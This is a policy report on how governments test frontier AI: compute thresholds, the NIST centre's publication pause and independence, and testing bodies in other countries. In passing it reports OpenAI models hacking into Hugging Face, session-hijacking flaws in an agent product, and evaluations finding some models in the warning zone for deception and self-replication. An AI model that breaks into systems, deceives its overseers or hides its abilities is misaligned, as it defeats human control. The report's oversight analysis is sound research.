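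Cloud companies have independent evidence because they record how many chips each customer used, and for how long, to bill them. Erben and colleagues consider it technically feasible to use these records. The obstacles are mostly legal and commercial. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, cloud customers expect confidentiality, and some AI developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as the cloud provider. A developer could also split a job among several providers.

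Finding a run that nobody has declared is harder. Public announcements and chip sales help to show who owns a large cluster, and few companies own one big enough. Order 14110 made owners report such clusters directly. Some proposals would also have governments look for hidden clusters with satellite images or electricity data. Large training jobs do show up in power use. In a passage that Willison quotes, Meta described tens of thousands of chips speeding up or pausing together, which caused swings of tens of megawatts across a data centre. An electricity company might well notice such swings. To work out the number of operations from power data, an inspector would also need to know the type of chip, the number format and the utilisation, which an electricity meter does not record.

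Under the most ambitious proposal, chips would keep a tamper-resistant log of their activity for inspectors to read. If every large cluster had such chips, inspectors could check declared runs and find undeclared ones without relying on the developer's word. Erben and colleagues say that the technology "is not available yet" and that it would need cooperation among governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world. For now, published compute totals are self-reported, though a regulator with the necessary legal power and staff can make some checks.

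### A weak guide to danger, but a cheap filter

Even a perfect count of training compute would not show whether a model is dangerous. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and ability is becoming less predictable, that small models often beat larger ones, and that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold has a clear scientific basis. Good evidence supports the first two points. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a benchmark of school mathematics. Extra training on well-chosen synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using only about 2% of the original compute.

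Compute also doesn't measure what a model knows about a particular subject. Across 231 language models, larger training runs were associated with better text prediction, but Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute predicts performance on individual tasks poorly. Two models trained with the same amount of compute might differ greatly in their knowledge of viruses, and a weather model could exceed 10^23 without being able to answer questions. The Commission therefore excludes that kind of model from its definition of general-purpose AI.

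Supporters of thresholds mostly accept this and defend compute as a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the best measure for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, because it is quantifiable and correlates with capability and risk. A developer can calculate it with a few multiplications, whereas a proper test for biological risk may take experts weeks. Developers also usually know the figure before training starts, and Erben and colleagues think they can be confident of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the main run. The filter also excludes almost everyone else from scrutiny, since few universities or small firms can pay for 10^25 operations, which Erben and colleagues estimate would cost roughly $7 million.

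Compute is hard to replace as a filter, but it works less well as a fixed threshold. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Starting from the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, two more years of growth at that rate would lead to runs of between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27, far above every threshold in law. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. A regulator with a few dozen evaluators could not examine them all closely.

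Erben and colleagues therefore recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, with the aim of covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Better training methods are a reason to lower it instead, because each year developers can reach the same ability with less compute. Raising the threshold keeps the focus on the largest models but misses smaller ones as they gain the same dangerous abilities. Lowering it would cover those smaller models, but the rule would soon apply to hundreds of models. Raising it is the better way to use the threshold as a filter, as long as officials have another way to reach a small model that turns out to be dangerous. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities. Korea's draft safety notice also combined 10^26 with risk-based criteria, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry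 of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, called the compute threshold blunt and preferred performance-based oversight.

The threshold in Order 14409 is based on performance. The White House text contains no compute figure, so the classified hacking tests apply to models of any size. These tests measure the danger the order addresses much more directly than compute does. But officials need a working model to test, and developers cannot calculate the result themselves. With a compute threshold, developers could know before training begins, and without seeing anything secret, when to approach the government. Officials could then use the classified tests to determine which of those models are dangerous.

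## What happens to the results, and how independent the testers are

If government testers find that an unreleased model can take control of a popular web browser, they can tell the developer, other agencies, the White House and, with their superiors' permission, the public. No federal law requires any of them to act on the finding, so the testers must rely on persuasion. That became harder in 2026 because officials restricted what the NIST centre could publish.

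### Who hears about a finding

Testers usually report their findings to the developer in confidence, and this can work well. In September 2025, OpenAI said the NIST centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

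By the following summer, the centre's contribution was harder to see. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited Britain's AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the NIST centre with none. The centre's results are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it found less than the British institute or the companies kept its findings private.

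Other agencies can learn of a result through the TRAINS task force. For the classified hacking tests under Order 14409, the NSA's director decides when to share an assessment with developers. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also noted that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so the public has depended on officials choosing to publish the results.

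### The June order to stop publishing

In early June 2026, Trump administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Order 14409. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the Journal's story, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

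The administration has said little publicly about its reasons for the pause. The Journal's unnamed sources linked it to the new order, and the Journal described growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

A short pause in publishing results was arguably reasonable. The Treasury, NSA and CISA had until 1 August to set a secret threshold for hacking ability, and detailed public scores might have helped outsiders work out what it was. But this is a weak reason to withhold reports on other topics, such as how well a model resists hijacking, or to continue the pause once the threshold was ready.

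Rivalry within the government may also have played a part. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, and the Journal called it a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In May, before the pause, the Commerce Department had removed without explanation a section of its website about the centre's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, Transformer reported.

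Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made one of the clearest objections. On 26 June, he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He accepted the need for the NSA's classified work, but argued that public test results help other researchers and companies build better tests, and that the centre had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He cited two of the centre's evaluations, both of DeepSeek models.

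### What the centre published afterwards

The centre published its report on GLM-5.2 in early July, about two weeks after Budd's letter. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute followed on 23 July, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. An Associated Press (AP) article of 8 November, carried by ABC News, therefore overstates the case when it says that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The AP also reported that Congress began asking in August about the missing reports.

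All three of those models are Chinese. The centre does not seem to have published a comparable report on an American model since June, though its reports on Chinese models include American ones for comparison. In late 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with results from hacking and biology tests that the institutes ran before each model's release.

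The pattern may exist only because American companies give the centre unreleased models in confidence, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.2 and write about it. Whatever the reason, a hospital choosing between an American model and a Chinese one can read a detailed government account of the faults of only the Chinese one. Even if every number in the centre's reports on Chinese models is correct, publishing only on its country's competitors will make it look as if it is promoting American products.

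### The Mythos and Fable restriction

The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Mythos and Fable on 12 June, three days after the Journal's story. The centre's tests were well placed to influence the decision, since the centre is part of the department. Its staff seem to have tested the model days earlier, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what it could do.

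Transformer nevertheless concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence. It attributed the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI czar David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence, although his department imposed the controls. Transformer repeats Politico's list of officials in the early discussions, which includes the Commerce official responsible for export controls and several White House aides, but not Fall.

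Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access. Transformer describes the centre as similarly peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Much of it concerns who took part in discussions, but a test result can change a decision through a short briefing paper even if its author takes no part in them. Transformer was also arguing for a stronger centre, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports a good deal of AI safety work. Testers should not have the final say in any case, because elected officials and their appointees are the right people to weigh the risk of hacking against the model's defensive uses and the cost to the company.

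More seriously, there is no public record of what the testers found. Without a summary of the results, outsiders cannot judge whether the restriction was proportionate to the danger. They also cannot rule out a political motive, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Publishing test results would make it easier to detect when a government restricts a fairly safe model because of a grudge or lets a dangerous one through to please the industry.

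### The director and the White House

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Concern about a director who will test a recent employer's models is reasonable, but the usual solution is to keep him out of decisions about that company. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI. Burns's successor, Fall, resigned in July, leaving the job open again.

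Anyone who becomes director now knows that the White House can end the job within a week. That might make a director hesitate to pass on an unwelcome result, though no public evidence shows that any director has done so.

The centre's reporting line has also become less clear. Two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff, told the AP that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters had relayed a more specific report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April.

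A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI because of coordination problems with Commerce. That argument is plausible after the Mythos episode. A tester who reports directly to the president's science adviser may have more influence than one several layers down in Commerce, and some observers think the change could also bring the centre more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, and instead pointed to its new AI task force and the report on AI risk that Trump had commissioned.

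Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The centre has never had a court's independence, because the commerce secretary oversees it and the president can dismiss the secretary. But an ordinary chain of command at least slows interference and leaves a record, while an informal arrangement may leave no record of what the staff reported or what anyone asked them to change.

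Kratsios also has conflicting roles. As science adviser he leads the Genesis Mission, so he would be responsible both for speeding up the use of AI in science and for receiving the centre's findings about its dangers.

### Budget and staff

Published comparisons of the American and British budgets differ because they use different American totals. The AP puts the NIST centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

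A small budget can limit a testing centre's independence as well as the number of tests it runs. A centre that cannot afford to build its own tools, or to spend weeks setting up an unfamiliar model, needs more help from the developer. It also has more to lose if the developer stops cooperating.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may want better tests, but it may also prefer to have a skilled federal tester with no power to block a release, rather than a regulator that could.

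### What the Atomic Energy Commission got wrong

The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It promoted nuclear power, licensed reactors and owned the laboratories that studied reactor accidents, so the same five commissioners oversaw all three.

The trouble was especially clear in a dispute over emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor needs backup water to keep its fuel from melting. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the water failed to reach the core. The commission's interim rules still treated the cooling systems as adequate. At hearings that began in 1972, experts from its own laboratories in Idaho and at Oak Ridge testified that they had serious doubts, and some said headquarters had discouraged open discussion. The commission had also favoured work on a new type of reactor over safety research on existing ones. In 1974, Congress passed the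 law that split the commission.

The comparison with AI testing is limited because neither the NIST centre nor a DOE laboratory can approve or block an AI model. Utilities needed a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, so a lenient commission could allow an unsafe reactor to operate. A lenient AI test does less direct harm. Congress also can't repeat its 1974 solution of taking away the licensing power, because the AI testers don't have one.

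But the Idaho scientists did not license reactors either. The commission's interest in promoting nuclear power influenced which experiments got money and who heard about the results. A laboratory that only tests AI could face the same pressures, and the June publication halt closely resembles the discouragement the nuclear scientists described.

The Commerce Department resembles the old commission more closely than any laboratory does. It promotes American industry, it contains the NIST centre, and in June 2026 it used its export powers to take a model off the market. DOE promotes and tests AI but does not appear to have restricted a model. The NSA helps write the classified hacking test, and its director decides which models meet the threshold, but promoting the industry is not its purpose.

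The 1974 law gave the nuclear regulator its own research office, but that office still pays DOE's laboratories to do much of its work. The regulator chooses the questions and decides how to use the answers, while the laboratories supply experts and equipment. An AI testing body could similarly use a Genesis supercomputer without reporting to the people who run Genesis.

### When the company under test is also a supplier

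OpenAI has promised $200 million to the Genesis consortium, and DOE's laboratories may also have to evaluate OpenAI's models. Laboratory scientists seem unlikely to falsify results, since a weapons scientist who did so would risk a clearance and a career for computing credits that mostly benefit other people. But a laboratory director might postpone an awkward test, accept limited access to a model, or agree to keep a bad result private. The rules of the 2025 jam session already limited what the laboratories could publish about named models without the companies' consent.

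Laboratories may also be biased towards finding danger, because alarming results help to justify a larger testing budget.

DOE could reduce both biases fairly cheaply by giving test teams their own budgets and having them report to managers who do not negotiate with AI companies. A second laboratory could also help by rerunning the tests. DOE does not seem to have published such rules for its AI evaluations.

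### Writing the centre into law or moving it

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most modest of the main proposals affecting the testers. It would write the NIST centre into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

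A statute would prevent a president from simply abolishing the centre. But it would not necessarily have saved Burns's job or prevented the publication halt. To do so, it would have to state when the centre must publish and on what grounds the president could dismiss its director. However, in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the sole head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a powerful regulator, from dismissal at will. The director of a centre that only tests might be easier to protect, so giving the centre more power could make its director less secure.

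The act also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. It would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Most Democrats do not support the draft because it would also override some state AI laws.

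Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Defense Department, the State Department or DOE, because Commerce's aim of economic growth can conflict with safety. DOE has experts with security clearances, secure computers and supercomputing agreements with AI companies. The agreements would help with access, but they also contribute to the conflict of interest. Moving to DOE would give the centre better facilities but put it under the department that runs Genesis. Congress ended a similar arrangement in 1974.

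A separate agency would avoid that conflict, but it would need its own secure facilities and might have little influence. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry and would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A department of that rank would be harder to ignore, but to pass the bill, Congress would also have to agree to the ban, which goes far beyond independent testing.

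### Making the tests compulsory

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in DOE's evaluation programme before release, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. DOE would no longer need a company's permission to test such a model, and a president could not end the programme by revoking an order.

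As introduced, the bill requires developers to take part but sets no pass mark, so a model could do badly and still go on sale. It also does little about DOE's conflict of interest. Compulsory access would make the laboratories less dependent on the goodwill of the companies they test, but their scientists would still rely on those companies for research tools.

In September, a bipartisan group of senators was working on a broader bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A power to block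 models would give test results real consequences. It would also make Commerce responsible for promoting, testing and approving AI, a combination of roles that caused trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission.

In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked senators on 16 September to make independent audits mandatory, have the government rather than the companies set the standards, and let states go beyond federal rules. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also called for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing in a framework she published in October, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026).

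### Outside assessors and resident examiners

Mingyan Liu's proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would add a check on the NSA, because nobody outside the government can now catch a mistake in its decisions on covered models. Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Contractors run these centres for the government under long-term agreements that restrict their outside work. Liu suggests four, including centres run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

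Liu accepts that an additional assessor would take time and money. The assessors would also not be fully independent of the agency they were checking, the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, and the NSA sponsors one of Liu's four candidates, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor with a different sponsor would be better. Sixteen of DOE's 17 laboratories have the same legal form as Liu's candidates, and some have the necessary clearances, though their ties to AI companies would count against them.

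Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive models early. That would help a power company see whether it qualifies and make favouritism easier to spot.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would go further. NIST, DOE's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define a set of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be modelled on how DOE classifies nuclear hazards and how health officials classify work with dangerous microbes. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to their facilities and models, much as bank examiners do at large banks. The proposal does not name the agency that would employ them.

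The examiners could see problems while a developer still had time to fix them, which would be a major improvement on testing shortly before launch. But the agency would also need the power and will to make the developer fix them. Federal Reserve examiners had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed in March 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time. Examiners who spend years at one company may also come to share its outlook, so an agency would need to rotate them.

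The hazard levels would be harder to define than the proposal implies. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. No comparable quantity exists for an AI model, and the same model can become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools. Six months may be enough to agree on levels, but probably not to show that tests can reliably assign models to them.

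None of the bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

| Proposal | Problem it would address | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The centre has no statutory basis and little money | House committee considered it in June 2026; not enacted |
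| Great American AI Act | The centre is small and buried within NIST | Discussion draft, not introduced as of July 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Companies can refuse testing | Introduced September 2025; not enacted |
| Bipartisan Senate bill | Test results have no binding effect | Under negotiation in September 2026; not enacted |
| Sanders bill | No department has the job of policing AI | Announced September 2026; not enacted |
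| Cantwell framework | Standards and testing are voluntary | Principles published October 2026; not a bill |
| Liu's outside assessors | The NSA helps set the standard and applies it | Policy proposal, October 2026 |
| Unsigned November framework | Companies choose and check their own safeguards | Policy proposal, November 2026 |

The administration could fix the publication problem without waiting for Congress by letting the NIST centre release a short summary for each American model once the model is on sale. The summary could cover the test conditions and whether the developer fixed the problems the centre found, but leave out the test questions and any attack method that still worked. A later president could stop the summaries, but people would notice.

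## How other countries arrange the same work

Britain, the European Union, Korea, Japan, Canada and France all have public bodies that evaluate advanced AI, but none has fully separated its evaluators from the officials who promote AI. The two groups usually work in the same ministry or agency under different managers. China's best-known public assessments of frontier risk come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds large models.

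### Britain moves its testers to the centre of government

Until July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department also ran the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. That month a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. Responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the Sovereign AI Unit went to the business department.

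The testers therefore no longer share a ministry with the people who invest in AI companies. But the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and efforts to get civil servants to use AI. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office is meant to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth, so the institute still works alongside people whose job is to promote AI.

Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026, then became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the taskforce. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credited Leung with building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres.

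The overlap helps because an official with both roles can take a worrying test result straight to the prime minister. The NIST centre, by contrast, seems to have had little say when the US government restricted Mythos and Fable. Transformer judges that the British institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart, although neither has regulatory powers. It also notes that the British institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

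The institute already had a much larger budget than the NIST centre. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it, over an unstated period, and another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. The same package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab appears to be separate from the institute, but the British government will still depend on the two companies for research tools while it tests their models, much as DOE does.

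Companies give the institute access to those models voluntarily. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three months later, when the White House asked companies to test in America first, the institute had no legal right to see their new models.

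The AI Security Institute studies some risks that are not among the NIST centre's published priorities. For example, it took part in a study of political persuasion in *Science*. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and researchers compared their opinions before and after. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

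In late November the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The warning shows that the institute can still publish bad news from the centre of government. But it is weaker evidence of independence than a finding that embarrassed the government would be, because Burnham was calling for an international agreement on AI at the time and the warning helped his case.

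### A measurement contract

In January 2026 Britain's science department chose the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, without a competition to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030 and is worth £10.5 million before tax, according to the official procurement notice, Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement*. That is about £2.6 million a year.

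In its contract notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology asks for new testing tools and for research on good evaluation practice, "with a focus on highly capable AI systems". The National Physical Laboratory scheduled a launch event for 10 November, and its *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* describes three areas of work: measurement science, help for industry with testing, and coordination.

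This separates the people who improve the tests from those who run them on each new model. The laboratory does not sell a frontier model, so it is at some distance from AI developers. It is close to the government's AI policy, however, because its job includes supporting the AI testing industry and it is a company whose annual report the minister for AI presents to Parliament, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *NPL Management Limited annual report and financial statements 2025* (2026).

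### The European office that enforces and promotes

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers than any of the other testers. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the office demand documents, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access to it, Article 93 lets it order a company to fix a problem or take a model off the market, and Article 101 provides for fines (Gao, 2026).

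The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. For a company with annual sales of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion, so refusing to cooperate would cost more than cooperating. The NIST centre and the British institute have no comparable power to fine companies.

The office also promotes AI. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it has units for innovation policy and for "Excellence in AI and Robotics" alongside its AI Safety unit. It supports a strategy to get more European businesses to use AI, and an initiative to develop new uses for generative AI in 14 industries. Some of its staff therefore judge whether a model is too risky while others try to speed up adoption.

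The European arrangement resembles the old Atomic Energy Commission more closely than Britain's does, because the European office has real power over products. But the AI Act limits its discretion. Officials can decide how thoroughly to investigate, but they can't waive a developer's duty to evaluate a high-risk model just because another unit wants the model used in European hospitals.

The EU AI Office may be constrained more by staffing than by conflicting aims. Its safety unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission gave a slightly higher figure when it told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. The office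 has also sought outside help through a €9 million tender for monitoring the risks of general-purpose models, according to Werner (2025), *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

Officials with legal powers also need to know where to look. After OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers, and another for businesses that build products on the developers' models.

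### How the Joint Research Centre helps

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, is a separate department from the one that contains the AI Office. It supplies methods and advice, while the AI Office makes decisions about individual companies.

In February 2026, researchers from both published a paper in *Science* on how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, and the paper turns that principle into three steps, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). Officials first check whether a test reveals enough about a specific risk (suitability). They then compare tests that are about equally informative and look for a less burdensome one (necessity). Finally, they weigh what the test reveals against its burden.

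Suppose two tests are equally good at showing whether a model can help someone grow a virus. One needs only ordinary access to the model, and the other needs the model's weights and a month of the developer's time. The necessity step rules out the second. But if the second test would also catch a model that hides its knowledge, it provides more information, and officials have to decide whether that justifies the burden.

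The method should help the Commission if a company challenges a demand in court. Its weakness is that someone has to estimate how informative each test is, which is hard for rare disasters because a test may seem useless for years before it detects a dangerous model. The researchers wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't bind the AI Office.

The Joint Research Centre also commissions studies from outside experts. The calculation of training compute came from one of these studies. Its *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) covers other ways to classify models, including by generality, capability and behaviour. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes a "dual-trigger" system, in which a regulator would consider both signs that a model has dangerous abilities and its results on safety benchmarks.

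Another study proposes using a model's reach, the number of people who use it, as a sign of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Reach makes sense for harms that grow with the audience, such as manipulation. It could mislead for weapons and hacking, where a few skilled criminals with a powerful model may do more damage than millions of ordinary users.

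### Korea, Japan, Canada and France

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, with a planned staff of about 30, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded body that also builds AI systems. Its testers can draw on colleagues who know how models work, but they may also have to evaluate technology that those colleagues helped to create. ETRI is not a leading developer of frontier models, so the conflict of interest is smaller when they test American or Chinese ones. The Korean testers have worked with Singapore's institute to examine whether AI agents leak private data while doing everyday office tasks.

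Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which does not compete to build large models. The agency also runs examinations for computer engineers and advises businesses on security. The institute published a guide to red teaming in September 2024, and a year later it released an open-source tool that companies can use to test their own systems. The economy ministry has a conflict of interest because it oversees the agency and also subsidises Japanese developers of AI models.

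That ministry also oversees the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), one of the safety institute's partners. AIST runs a supercomputer that researchers use to train Japanese language models, and it writes guidelines on the quality of machine learning systems. It is the nearest Japanese equivalent to a DOE laboratory, but it does not work on nuclear weapons.

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package that was mostly for computing power. The institute is part of the ministry responsible for industry and innovation. The National Research Council, a government research body with its own AI scientists, carries out projects that the government chooses, while the research charity CIFAR funds projects that academics propose. This gives university researchers some distance from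 the ministry, more than the National Research Council has. The institute's clearest contribution to evaluation has been its part in international joint tests.

France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025. The institute is a partnership of existing bodies and has no legal existence of its own. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, a government unit that advises digital regulators, the computer science institute Inria, and the national measurement laboratory, LNE.

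Inria develops AI software and did much of the early work on scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. LNE mainly tests other people's products, and uses its LEIA facilities to test AI systems and robots in simulated and physical environments. The French arrangement keeps builders and testers in different institutions but has them work on the same programme. It was quick and cheap to set up, but no single director can move staff from one member to another when a new model needs urgent testing.

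| Place | Main testers | Links with building or promoting AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office also handles AI strategy and adoption | Ministerial decision |
| UK | National Physical Laboratory | Supports the testing industry | Research contract |
| EU | AI Office, advised by the Joint Research Centre | Other units of the office promote AI | Statute |
| Korea | AI Safety Institute | Host, ETRI, develops AI | Statute |
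| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Ministry that oversees the host subsidises developers | Government decision |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute, National Research Council | Parent ministry promotes industry | Government decision |
| France | Members of INESIA | Inria develops AI; LNE mainly tests | Government decision |
| China | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Builds large models itself | Government-backed laboratory's own programme |

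### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with government backing. It develops the InternLM family of language models and releases many of its models with open weights. It also tests models from other developers, including American ones, for the kinds of danger that concern the NIST centre.

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework has six stages. A developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, tests the model, and compares the results with the thresholds. The developer then reduces the risks where necessary and oversees the process through governance measures such as audits.

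The two thresholds are a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks a danger the developer should not accept. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, a developer can release the model and monitor it as usual. Between the lines, the model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

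Testers classify a model by considering its deployment environment, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make harm possible. A model that can write ransomware poses little danger when a hospital's own security team uses it on an isolated network. If a criminal gang connects the same model to stolen passwords, all three elements of an attack are present. Considering the three together is more realistic than relying on a single test score, but it leaves more to the testers' judgment.

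A companion technical report applied the method to recent models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line in hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's minds.

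The biological and chemical results were less clear. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed study of how an attacker might use them. That caution was sensible because knowledge tests are a limited measure of what someone could do in a laboratory.

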